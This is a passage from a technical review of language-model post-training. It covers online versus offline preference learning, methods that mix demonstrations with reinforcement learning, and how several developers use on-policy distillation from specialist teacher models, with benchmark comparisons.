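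$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)\big] + H(\pi) = -\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi).$$

The fitted reward plus entropy is largest when $\pi = \hat\pi$, the policy from offline training, so offline training and reinforcement learning on the fitted reward end at the same policy. For example, suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and annotators prefer B 80 per cent of the time. Offline training makes B four times as likely as A. The fitted reward is $\log 4$ higher for B than for A, so maximising reward plus entropy also makes B four times as likely.

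The result holds for any number of comparisons, however poorly they cover the possible responses, but it assumes that the trainer solves each optimisation exactly. A second theorem extends it to a reference model, if the best policy is in the set being searched. A third concerns SPIN, which treats demonstrations as preferred responses and the model's own samples as rejected ones. In a linear version of SPIN, the samples contribute only the average score, which is zero, so the expected update is the same as in fine-tuning.

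### Testing explanations on summaries

Swamy and colleagues then compared online and offline DPO, using the same settings for both. They trained Pythia models to write summaries of Reddit posts, which GPT-4o judged. For online training, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Online DPO produced clearly better summaries. It also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human judgements.

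This design rules out several explanations for the online advantage. Both versions had the same optimiser and the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, and the advantage did not come from extra training steps. Easier optimisation from redundant samples does not explain it, because nearly tripling the number of prompts brought almost no improvement. Training reward models on more diverse data does not explain it either, because online training still improved the offline model when all the comparisons came from one model.

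Another explanation is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared ordinary reward models, which give each whole response a single score, with ones that sum a policy's token log-probabilities. The ordinary models were better at choosing the best of several new samples, but they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons from the training distribution, so their advantage was not limited to unfamiliar responses.

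Their preferred explanation is a *generation–verification gap*. Judging a summary is often simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn its task from fewer examples than a policy can. In their maze analogy, a judge only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy must pick the right turn in every cell. In their experiments, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging is the simpler task.

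### Why the theorems allow a gap

The theorems establish where training ends if it searches every reward model and every policy in two equivalent sets and optimises exactly. They do not cover how quickly a neural network finds a good member of either set from limited data. If training tends to find simple functions first, the reward model will come from a small set of simple rewards. The second stage's search is then usefully restricted to policies that are optimal for those rewards, while offline training searches all policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, online training gives the maximum-likelihood policy within this smaller set.

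Converting a reward into a policy is also harder than the reverse. Each token's log-probability under the policy must reflect all the ways the response might continue, much as the value of a move in a game depends on the total reward that follows. Deriving those probabilities from a simple reward requires solving a reinforcement-learning problem. With DPO, the policy must learn these complicated probabilities directly from the comparisons.

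If the hypothesis is right, the online advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues first tested this by limiting summaries to two words, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. Such short responses leave little room for the model's contexts to differ from those in the data, so this test does not distinguish their explanation from one based on contexts. They then kept summaries at normal length but scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human reference summary in order. Judging well then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows the reference can write it out. Online training brought no improvement, while another pass of offline training helped slightly. This second test is stronger evidence because the model still wrote full-length responses.

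The gap should also close with unlimited comparisons, since the data would determine the policy everywhere. In the original summary task, the online advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points as Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data, up to the full set of human comparisons. They infer that a policy trained directly on comparisons would need far more than the dataset contains to write summaries as well as the online policy does.

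## Training runs that mix demonstrations and the model's own outputs

If a model fails every attempt at a problem, GRPO and MaxRL make no update. A demonstration of how to solve the problem would still provide one. Since both kinds of update are weighted log-likelihoods, a trainer can add them in one loss, and several groups have built methods that do this. The methods differ mainly in how much weight they give demonstrations.

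### Demonstrations among the rollouts

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, which treats a demonstration as one more rollout. For each mathematics problem, the model generates seven rollouts, and the trainer adds a correct response from DeepSeek-R1 as the demonstration. The advantage of each response is its reward minus the mean of all eight rewards. If all seven rollouts fail, the demonstration has an advantage of 0.875 and each rollout has −0.125. If four succeed, the demonstration's advantage is 0.375, and if all seven succeed, every advantage is zero. Demonstrations therefore lose their influence on problems the model has learned to solve.

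Importance sampling would also multiply each demonstrated token's weight by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under R1. Yan and colleagues set R1's probability to 1, which lets them use existing datasets and ignore differences in tokenisation. A token with probability $p$ under the model then has a weight of $p$ times the advantage, which is DFT's weight scaled by the advantage. The side effect was also similar. Training favoured demonstrated tokens that the model already considered likely, and entropy collapsed faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning. LUFFY therefore replaces $p$ in the objective with $p/(p+0.1)$, which changes the weight to

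$$\hat A\,\frac{0.1\,p}{(p+0.1)^2}.$$

Leaving the advantage aside, the weight on a token with probability 0.01 rises from 0.01 to 0.083, and the weight on a token with probability 0.9 falls from 0.9 to 0.09. The weight is largest at a probability of 0.1. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) tried 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2 for the constant when reproducing LUFFY, and also chose 0.1.

The demonstrations helped most on problems where the model's own outputs earned no reward. On a set of hard problems, the training reward of Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero under ordinary reinforcement learning but rose steadily under LUFFY.

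### Switching by pass rate

Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), which Lv and colleagues built alongside their four-part estimator, uses either fine-tuning or reinforcement learning for each problem. The model writes eight responses. If the share of correct ones is at or below a threshold, the trainer fine-tunes on a demonstration. Otherwise, it uses those responses for reinforcement learning. The threshold was 0 for Qwen models and 2/8 for Llama. With a threshold of 0, the trainer fine-tunes 66 per cent of the time on a problem with a pass rate of 5 per cent, but only 0.4 per cent of the time on one with a pass rate of 50 per cent. As the models improved, the share of demonstrations fell and then levelled off at a small value. The shift towards reinforcement learning came later for a 1.5-billion-parameter model than for a 7-billion-parameter one.

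With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HPT scored 33.0 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 26.1 for LUFFY, but on AIME 2025 it scored 21.9, slightly below the 22.8 of fine-tuning alone. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, HPT scored 52.7 per cent and LUFFY 49.8. HPT also had the best average with Llama-3.1-8B, at 18.2 against 13.2 for LUFFY, and with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at 41.9 against 36.9 for fine-tuning. Its coverage at 1,024 attempts was higher overall than that of either fine-tuning or GRPO, the two methods it combines.

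In ablations on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, raising the threshold to 1/8 or 2/8, which meant more fine-tuning, lowered the average from 41.9 to 38.7 or 39.0, respectively. Replacing the fine-tuning step with LUFFY's treatment of demonstrations lowered it to 38.1, and a tuned combination of fine-tuning and LUFFY's treatment reached 40.3. On problems the model could not solve, a plain weight of 1 therefore worked better than LUFFY's more elaborate weight.

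*Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares the losses of several other methods. SRFT sums four loss terms, two of them with weights that depend on entropy. Prefix-RFT gives the model the opening of a demonstration and lets it write the rest, so the early contexts come from the demonstrator and the later ones from the model. Results can be fragile. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) found that, with only 128 demonstrations, HPT did better with fine-tuning alone than with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combined. SRFT repeatedly collapsed in the implementation included with HPT's code.

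### A corrected baseline

The usual alternative to mixing is to fine-tune first and then run reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that two software bugs had weakened this baseline in many papers on mixed training. The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When users split a batch into parts and kept the optimiser in CPU memory to save GPU memory, the optimiser received only the first part's gradients. The mixed methods ran on different software, so the bug affected only the fine-tuning in the baseline.

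The table gives average scores on the same six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Method | Yan and colleagues | Lv and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 44.1 | 44.5 | 52.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 46.5 | 57.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 49.8 | 46.3 |
| HPT | – | 52.7 | – |

Corrected fine-tuning alone nearly matched HPT. The two-stage method scored 3.8 points higher than the best published mixed method, SRFT, which scored 53.2. A version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning instead of 500 still beat all the mixed methods on mathematics and used less computation. With Llama-3.1-8B, the lead was 22.2 points. Fine-tuning had taught Llama enough for reinforcement learning to start at a training reward of about 60 per cent, whereas the mixed methods started near zero and improved slowly.

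Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY only once and got a score below both earlier ones, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that run because the published scores are also below 57.0. This doesn't show that mixing is inherently worse, because the separate fine-tuning stage used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, while HPT used $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for both demonstrations and rollouts. When Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned with SRFT's settings, which included that lower rate and a larger batch, the score on a similar set of benchmarks fell from 53.8 to 48.3. The bugs don't affect HPT's ablations, because these compare mixed methods with each other, but HPT's advantage over staged training has disappeared.

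### Past successes as demonstrations

The stored responses can come from the model itself instead of a stronger model. *Good Experience Maximization* trains the model towards a mixture of its past successes and new ones. A policy gradient fits only the model's current successes, so the model can lose a correct solution that it stops sampling. Fine-tuning on a buffer of old successes can miss new ones. Suppose a verifier accepts both B and C, and 95 per cent of the model's successes are now B. If the buffer contains equal numbers of each, weighting old and new successes equally gives a target of 72.5 per cent B and 27.5 per cent C.

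The paper proves that the target gives the highest possible expected reward at convergence, provided the model can represent it. It also derives an update that moves the model's distribution in a straight line toward the target and guarantees an improvement at each step. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of responses, so it rises steadily along that line whenever the target's expected reward is higher than the model's. Both this version and an ordinary likelihood version performed about as well as leading methods, and better when rewards were sparse.

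### One loss from pretraining onwards

Song and colleagues extended mixing to all of training, including pretraining and *midtraining*, a stage of further training on curated text. In their system, every example is a sequence of tokens, each with a non-negative weight. All examples go into one buffer, and one trainer minimises the weighted negative log-likelihood, divided by the number of tokens outside the prompts.

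| Source | Prompts | Target responses | Weight of each response token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and midtraining | None | Text of the corpus | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | Instructions | Demonstrations | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks with a verifier | The model's correct responses | 1 divided by the pass rate if correct, otherwise 0 |

The last weight is MaxRL's. If two of 16 rollouts are correct, each token in those two has a weight of 8. Staged training is the special case in which all examples come from one source at a time. A separate program generates rollouts with a recent copy of the model while training continues, so the target is the success-conditioned distribution of a slightly older model. In some of the larger runs, the newest available rollouts were 12 to 44 updates old.

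The first experiments trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens of general text and 510 million tokens of worked puzzles. In each puzzle, the model has to figure out which floor of a tower each person lives on. Reinforcement learning then added clues that combined familiar operations in new ways, and one setting also added larger puzzles. The unified runs mixed worked puzzles into the last fifth of pretraining and again into reinforcement learning. The staged runs trained on the puzzles separately, for one, two or four passes at two learning rates.

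The best unified runs were more accurate than the best staged run in both settings, and also on puzzles with 12 people, a size absent from all training data. The best staged run solved 24.5 per cent of the test puzzles in the easier setting, 16.9 per cent in the harder one and 5.6 per cent with 12 people. But Song and colleagues tried 25 unified mixtures and only six staged configurations, and chose the best of each by test score, which favours the approach with more attempts.

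The result was less one-sided at equal compute, which Song and colleagues measured by counting pretraining, midtraining, generating rollouts and training on them. Unified training was best at the smallest and largest compute budgets, but staged training gave better accuracy and coverage at intermediate ones. Unified training was best at almost every budget only on the 12-person puzzles.

Scores before reinforcement learning predicted final scores poorly. The selected staged model initially solved 1.9 per cent of the easier test puzzles and the unified models at most 1.3 per cent, but the best unified models ended with higher scores. Among the staged models, the one with the highest initial score (2.1 per cent) had the lowest final score (12.2 per cent).

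The models differed most in how much they forgot. Before reinforcement learning, every unified model had a loss of 2.54 nats per token on held-out pretraining text, the same as without any puzzles. The staged model that forgot least had a loss of 4.14, and the one that later solved the most puzzles had a loss of 12.36. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give 10.8. However, the unified models kept training on general text while they learned the puzzles, whereas the staged models trained only on puzzles. A staged run could also include some general text, so this comparison is stronger evidence for rehearsing old data than for using a single loss.

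### Mathematics with a larger model

The second set of experiments used a model with 0.76 billion parameters. After pretraining and then midtraining, it received 12,000 reinforcement learning updates on mathematics problems, with up to 5 per cent of tokens coming from another corpus, which held 240 million tokens of web text, mathematics, code and other material. The staged model trained on that corpus before reinforcement learning. In the table, coverage is over 32 attempts, SciQ is a set of science questions, and the loss column gives the change in nats per token on held-out corpus text.

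| Training | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics coverage | Coding accuracy | Change in loss | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.2 | 57.7 | 16.5 | 0 | 51.0 |
| Staged | 24.2 | 68.6 | 20.6 | +0.047 | 53.0 |
| 0% corpus text | 24.8 | 68.9 | 20.3 | +0.074 | 50.2 |
| 0.5% | 24.3 | 68.3 | 16.5 | −0.087 | 62.0 |
| 2% | 24.0 | 69.6 | 15.4 | −0.127 | 67.0 |
| 5% | 23.9 | 69.7 | 15.9 | −0.147 | 65.1 |

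Mixing did not improve accuracy in mathematics, and it lowered coding accuracy by about four to five points. It slightly raised coverage at the larger proportions, lowered loss on corpus text and improved answers to science questions, raising the SciQ score from 51 to 67. Reinforcement learning alone had barely lowered that score, so the rise came from new learning rather than from preventing forgetting. Some of the drop in coding accuracy came from the corpus's own code. When Song and colleagues removed the three main code sources from the 0.5 per cent mixture, coding accuracy rose from 16.5 to 18.7 per cent.

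A KL penalty is the usual alternative for limiting forgetting. Song and colleagues tried three strengths, without corpus text. Stronger penalties slowed the rise in loss, but the strongest also substantially reduced accuracy and coverage in mathematics. Every mixture with at least 0.2 per cent corpus text scored higher on the general-knowledge test MMLU than every run with a penalty, but the weaker penalties kept higher coding accuracy. Both methods are forms of likelihood training. For a sampled token, the penalty is $e^u - u - 1$, where $u$ is the token's log-probability under the original model minus its log-probability under the current one. With fresh rollouts, the expected gradient of this term equals the gradient of forward KL from the original model, so the original model acts as a teacher. Its targets cover only the contexts of mathematical rollouts and add nothing to what the model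 had learned before the run, whereas corpus text supplies other contexts and new labels.

Song and colleagues then trained the staged model and four of the unified models with the same reinforcement learning on coding problems, without corpus text. The unified models started with lower coding accuracy than the staged model but finished with higher accuracy. The model trained with the 5 per cent mixture reached 25.0 per cent on HumanEval+ and 32.7 per cent on MBPP+, two sets of programming problems, compared with 22.9 and 29.8 per cent for the staged model. Its coverage on MBPP+ was 58.5 per cent, compared with 52.1 per cent for the staged model. No model in the comparison had used the same asynchronous trainer without corpus text, so the trainer could account for part of the difference. However, final accuracy tended to rise with the proportion of corpus text, which suggests the mixture was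 a cause. In a similar test on general reasoning questions, two unified models also started behind the staged model and finished ahead.

### Weights hidden in the mixture

A single loss still requires a choice of how much each source should count, even if no coefficient appears in the formula. Let $N_R$ and $N_D$ be the summed weighted losses on rollouts and on static data, and $T_R$ and $T_D$ their token counts, including failed rollouts. The shared loss is

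$$\frac{N_R + N_D}{T_R + T_D} = \frac{T_R}{T_R+T_D}\left[\frac{N_R}{T_R} + \frac{T_D}{T_R}\,\frac{N_D}{T_D}\right].$$

The ratio of token counts therefore acts as the coefficient on the average static loss. Song and colleagues set the number of static examples from lengths measured before training, so if rollouts later double in length, a nominal 2 per cent share of static text falls to 1 per cent. Failures increase static text's share of the weight. If every rollout fails for half of the prompts, those rollouts add tokens to the denominator but contribute no gradient. With responses of equal length, static text then has 3.9 per cent of the total weight instead of 2 per cent.

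An alternative averaged each source separately and used a fixed coefficient, whose best value varied between configurations. It often did better on the harder puzzles, while the shared loss scored highest on the easier puzzles and the 12-person ones.

The choice between MaxRL and REINFORCE also changes the effective mixture. Because REINFORCE does not divide by the pass rate, rollouts for a prompt with a 25 per cent pass rate have a quarter of the weight, relative to static text, that they have under MaxRL. Consistent with this, REINFORCE with 0.5 and 1 per cent corpus text lowered the held-out loss by 0.120 and 0.144, about as much as MaxRL did with 2 and 5 per cent. The mixture may not explain all the differences between the two methods, since REINFORCE scored at least 69 per cent on SciQ and MaxRL at most 67 in all six settings where Song and colleagues compared them.

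Normalisation can act as a weight by accident. In the second bug that Limozin and colleagues found, the code averaged the loss within each part of a batch and then averaged the parts. If one part has 1,000 response tokens and another has 4,000, each token in the first counts four times as much as each token in the second. Fixing this raised the average fine-tuning score from 48.3 to 49.1. HPT's published formulas have a much larger imbalance because they divide the loss by length for demonstrations but not for rollouts. If the code follows them, a token in a 4,000-token demonstration has a weight of 0.00025, while a token in one of eight rollouts has a weight of one-eighth of the advantage.

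The schedule for mixing in corpus text also affects the results. Song and colleagues compared schedules that all averaged 0.5 per cent corpus text. A share that started at 2 per cent and fell to zero halfway through the run gave a coding accuracy of 18.9 per cent, compared with 16.5 per cent for a constant share, but it kept less of the reduction in loss (0.063 instead of 0.087). Mathematics scores were similar, so the better schedule depends on how much a developer values coding relative to the other abilities.

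These experiments give little guidance on the right mixture for a large model. Song and colleagues did not derive scaling laws or retune the learning rate for each mixture, and most runs had only one reinforcement-learning task. The researchers lacked the compute to mix data during the larger model's pretraining, so they tested unified training from pretraining onwards only with the 124-million-parameter model, on one family of puzzles.

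## What developers of large models do

Technical reports on large models show which training methods a developer adopted, and sometimes what they cost. They seldom show why a method worked, because repeating a full training run to test one change is too expensive. Most detailed reports come from developers who let anyone download their models, so they may not reflect what other companies do.

### The usual order of stages

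Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning and continues with reinforcement learning. Since 2025, many developers have added on-policy distillation at the end. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the four stages that Alibaba's Qwen team used for its largest Qwen3 models.

| Stage | Contexts and labels | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | Solutions by an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B | 1 if the solution passes the filters, otherwise 0 |
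| Reasoning reinforcement learning | The model's rollouts on 3,995 problems | GRPO's advantages |
| Thinking mode fusion | The model's own accepted solutions, plus curated short answers | 1 |
| General reinforcement learning | The model's rollouts on more than 20 kinds of task | Advantages from rules and judge models |

The third stage trains the model to answer with or without long reasoning, as the user prefers. Part of this stage is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, since the model itself generated the reasoning examples. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the last two stages raised the score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 73.0 to 85.0, but lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 83.8 to 81.4 per cent. The Qwen team accepted this loss to make the model more versatile.

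In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai describes fine-tuning on recorded agent sessions with the errors left in but excluded from the loss. The mistaken tokens have a weight of 0 and the corrections that follow have a weight of 1, so the model learns to recover from a mistake without learning to make it.

### Why fine-tuning comes first

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts. With 16 rollouts per prompt, only about one group in 600 contains a success. GRPO would therefore rarely update the model on these problems, whereas fine-tuning on a demonstration updates it immediately.

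On-policy distillation with reverse KL has a similar limit, since it barely raises the probability of a token that the student almost never produces. Thinking Machines therefore uses fine-tuning to make new tokens possible, and then reverse KL to select among the behaviours the model can already produce.

The first stage can be short. The Qwen team kept the number of examples and training steps low in the cold start, to leave more room for improvement by reinforcement learning. Some base models can do without this stage. Thinking Machines ran reinforcement learning directly on Qwen3-8B-Base. Chu and colleagues tried the same with a Llama model whose responses rarely earned a reward, but the attempt failed. Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, and pretraining may be enough for that.

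### The Qwen3 cost comparison

For its smaller models, the Qwen team replaced the four stages with two. The team first fine-tuned each small model on responses from larger Qwen3 models, then trained it to match a larger model's next-token probabilities on responses the small model had generated. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, this took a tenth as many GPU hours as the four-stage process.

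The team also compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, starting both from the same fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter checkpoint and using only mathematics and programming prompts. The numbers in brackets are coverage over 64 attempts.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | 42.0 | – |
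| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 60.3 | 1,800 |

The student generates the contexts in both methods. The main difference is that one method scores the whole response, while in distillation a teacher scores every token. Distillation gave higher accuracy with a tenth of the GPU hours. The evidence on coverage is much weaker, because the gain on each AIME is a single problem.

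The comparison assumes that a stronger teacher already exists. Qwen's teachers had gone through all four stages, including reinforcement learning, and the 1,800 hours cover only the transfer to the student. A developer can spread the compute used to train a teacher over many students, but the developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to distill.

### The Thinking Machines experiments

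Thinking Machines set out to replicate the Qwen result with public data. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with solutions by QwQ-32B, and the model scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70 per cent in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts with four rollouts each. The teacher was Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better than Qwen3-32B, but the compute estimate is based on Qwen3-32B.

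The claim that distillation takes 9 to 30 times less compute compares it with a fine-tuning run that Thinking Machines did not carry out. Over the first 400,000 prompts, the fine-tuned model's score rose with the logarithm of the number of prompts. Thinking Machines extended this trend and estimated that fine-tuning would reach 70 per cent at about two million prompts. The table gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to go from 60 to 70 per cent.

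| Method | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| More fine-tuning (extrapolated) | $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ |
| On-policy distillation | $8.4 \times 10^{19}$ | $8.2 \times 10^{19}$ |

If the teacher's solutions already exist, fine-tuning needs $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations to train the student, about nine times the total for distillation. If the teacher must first write them, the ratio is about 30. When the solutions exist, Thinking Machines estimates that fine-tuning takes about 18 times as many GPU hours as distillation. This ratio is higher than the one for operations because a teacher can score finished text in parallel.

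These ratios leave out the first 400,000 prompts, which both routes need. When those prompts are included, the whole route from the base model takes only 3.4 times less compute with distillation if the solutions exist, and 4.4 times less if they do not.

The extrapolation is also uncertain. Thinking Machines calls it optimistic for fine-tuning, because the trend might stall. Qwen2.5-7B reached only 55.5 per cent after fine-tuning on 800,000 prompts with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. But DeepSeek's own fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B reached 86 per cent, with an unpublished number of prompts, so fine-tuning on better data might take less compute than estimated. The comparison with reinforcement learning is even less direct, because Thinking Machines took Qwen's figure of 17,920 GPU hours and judged it roughly equal to the compute needed to fine-tune on two million prompts.

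In a separate, more direct comparison of the methods, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the teacher in under ten steps of distillation. With shorter rollouts and smaller batches, distillation used an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute than reinforcement learning. The compute for distillation excludes the reinforcement learning that produced the teacher. Thinking Machines interprets the result to mean that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, which distillation can then copy without repeating the search.

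Distillation can also restore abilities that fine-tuning has damaged. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of 70 per cent company documents and 30 per cent chat. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18 to 36 per cent, but its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 85 to 79. Thinking Machines then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher on general chat prompts, which raised the IFEval score to 83 and the company score to 41.

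### Several teachers for one student

Large developers use the same method to combine abilities that interfere with one another during training. They train a separate specialist for each domain, then distil all the specialists into one student. The student generates a rollout for each prompt, and the specialist for the prompt's domain scores the tokens.

Xiaomi used this method for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), most of the teachers came from separate reinforcement-learning runs on domains such as mathematics, coding and search, but a teacher could also be a fine-tuned model or the student itself. The weight of a sampled token was the teacher's log-ratio plus a multiple of an ordinary advantage based on the outcome.

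*GLM-5* describes a final distillation stage intended to recover abilities lost earlier in training. Its teachers are the final checkpoints of earlier stages, and its prompts come from those stages' training sets. The log-ratio replaces GRPO's advantage and requires no comparison between rollouts, so Z.ai reduced the number of rollouts per prompt from 32 to one.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek replaced a whole stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models as teachers, each with fine-tuning and then GRPO in its own domain. The student, which has 1.6 trillion parameters in its largest version, minimised reverse KL over the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Instead of storing a probability for every token at each position, DeepSeek saved the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recomputed the probabilities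 during training. This is strong evidence that the method is practical at this scale, but it does not establish how the same model would have performed after mixed reinforcement learning.

NVIDIA also used more than ten teachers for its 550-billion-parameter model, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The student had already been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on all domains together. The teachers' training varied more than at DeepSeek. NVIDIA trained the search teacher by fine-tuning, while it fine-tuned the general reasoning teacher on solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and then applied reinforcement learning. After a first round of distillation, NVIDIA trained some new teachers from the improved student and distilled again.

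Some of Nemotron's contexts were not fully on-policy. For most tool-use tasks, the student wrote one turn at a time instead of a complete session. For office tasks, the starting points came from recorded sessions of a stronger model.

Later reports show the method spreading to other sizes and subjects.

| Model | Teachers | What the loss compares in each student-written context |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Domain specialists and the student itself | Sampled token, plus an outcome reward |
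| GLM-5 | Checkpoints from earlier stages | Sampled token |
| DeepSeek-V4 | More than ten specialists | Whole vocabulary, reverse KL |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten specialists and the student itself | Sampled token |
| Solar Open 2 | Twelve specialists | Whole vocabulary, reverse KL |
| Micius-Flash | Four specialists | Teacher's 32 most likely tokens, forward KL |

The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) notes that adding teachers does not increase the total scoring work, because only one teacher scores each rollout. *Micius-Flash* (2026) groups all tokens outside the top 32 into one category, so the student must also match their total probability.

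*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a mixture of four specialists with shares of 30, 20, 20 and 20 per cent, plus 10 per cent for a copy of the student. A frozen copy affects training only once the student drifts from it, much like a KL penalty on the prompts assigned to it. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) reports that Xiaomi also used such a copy for MiMo-V2.5. NVIDIA left this stage out for the smaller Lightning model.

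### Where students fall short of their teachers

Xiaomi and NVIDIA published scores for students and teachers side by side. The last column gives the share of the teacher's initial lead that the student made up. SWE-Bench Verified tests software repairs, BrowseComp tests difficult web searches, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of hard academic questions.

| Model | Benchmark | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Share gained |
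|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | SWE-Bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | BrowseComp | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Terminal Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 173% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | SWE-Bench Verified | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 88% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | BrowseComp | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 67% |
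| Nemotron 3 Ultra | LiveCodeBench | 87.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 32% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | HLE | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 17% |

A student can surpass the teacher for one domain by learning from the teachers for other domains. NVIDIA suggests this happened on Terminal Bench, where the student's advantage was largest on data-science tasks that resemble office work. For MiMo, the outcome reward may also have contributed. MiMo's creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, even though the best available teacher there was an earlier version of the student itself.

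NVIDIA attributes the small gain on HLE to the reasoning teacher's advantage having come from DeepSeek's solutions. The student had never seen these solutions and rarely sampled that kind of reasoning. MiMo's weakest transfer, on BrowseComp, fits this explanation, because the teacher for that benchmark had learned by fine-tuning, while the other specialists in the comparison had used reinforcement learning.

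NVIDIA briefly fine-tuned the student on its teachers' training data before distillation, to bring it closer to them. This warmup raised the share gained from 10 to 67 per cent on BrowseComp and from 31 to 86 per cent on GDPval, a test of office tasks, but only from 11 to 17 per cent on HLE. The comparison does not include a model that received only the warmup, so some of the improvement may come directly from fine-tuning.

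*MOPD* (2026), a study of the method behind MiMo-V2-Flash, provides a more controlled test. It used a 30-billion-parameter student and replaced the specialist mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a stronger model with a different training history. The student's scores on two benchmarks fell from 51.5 to 45.6 and from 65.3 to 51.6. Some developers avoid this mismatch in training history by starting the specialists and the student from the same checkpoint, as in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026).

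A student can also fall short because it has had too little distillation. *Think Twice* (2026) reports that the student, Metis-1.6, failed to match the best scores of its reasoning and agent specialists after a single distillation step at a tenth of the intended learning rate. Its developers now plan 40 to 80 steps.

### Disagreement over the estimator

DeepSeek chose the whole vocabulary because it found that the sampled-token estimate was noisy and often made training unstable. In NVIDIA's preliminary experiments, however, matching the teacher's most likely tokens or its full distribution brought no improvement, and consistently did worse on some agent benchmarks, including Terminal Bench. NVIDIA hypothesizes that a teacher's probabilities become unreliable in unfamiliar contexts, and that matching all of them adds more error than judging only the token the student wrote.

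The experiments in *MOPD* support a version of this explanation. When the teachers were trained from the same starting model, the sampled-token and top-token losses gave similar results. With the outside mathematics teacher, training with the top-token loss collapsed around step 18, and the two scores that had fallen to 45.6 and 51.6 under the sampled-token loss fell below 1.

Student size may matter too. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) compares both kinds of loss for a document-reading student with 0.8 billion parameters and teachers with four billion. Matching several candidate tokens worked better, perhaps because a small student benefits more from seeing the teacher's preferences among alternatives. These developers used different teachers, tasks and batch sizes, so their results do not show which estimator is best.
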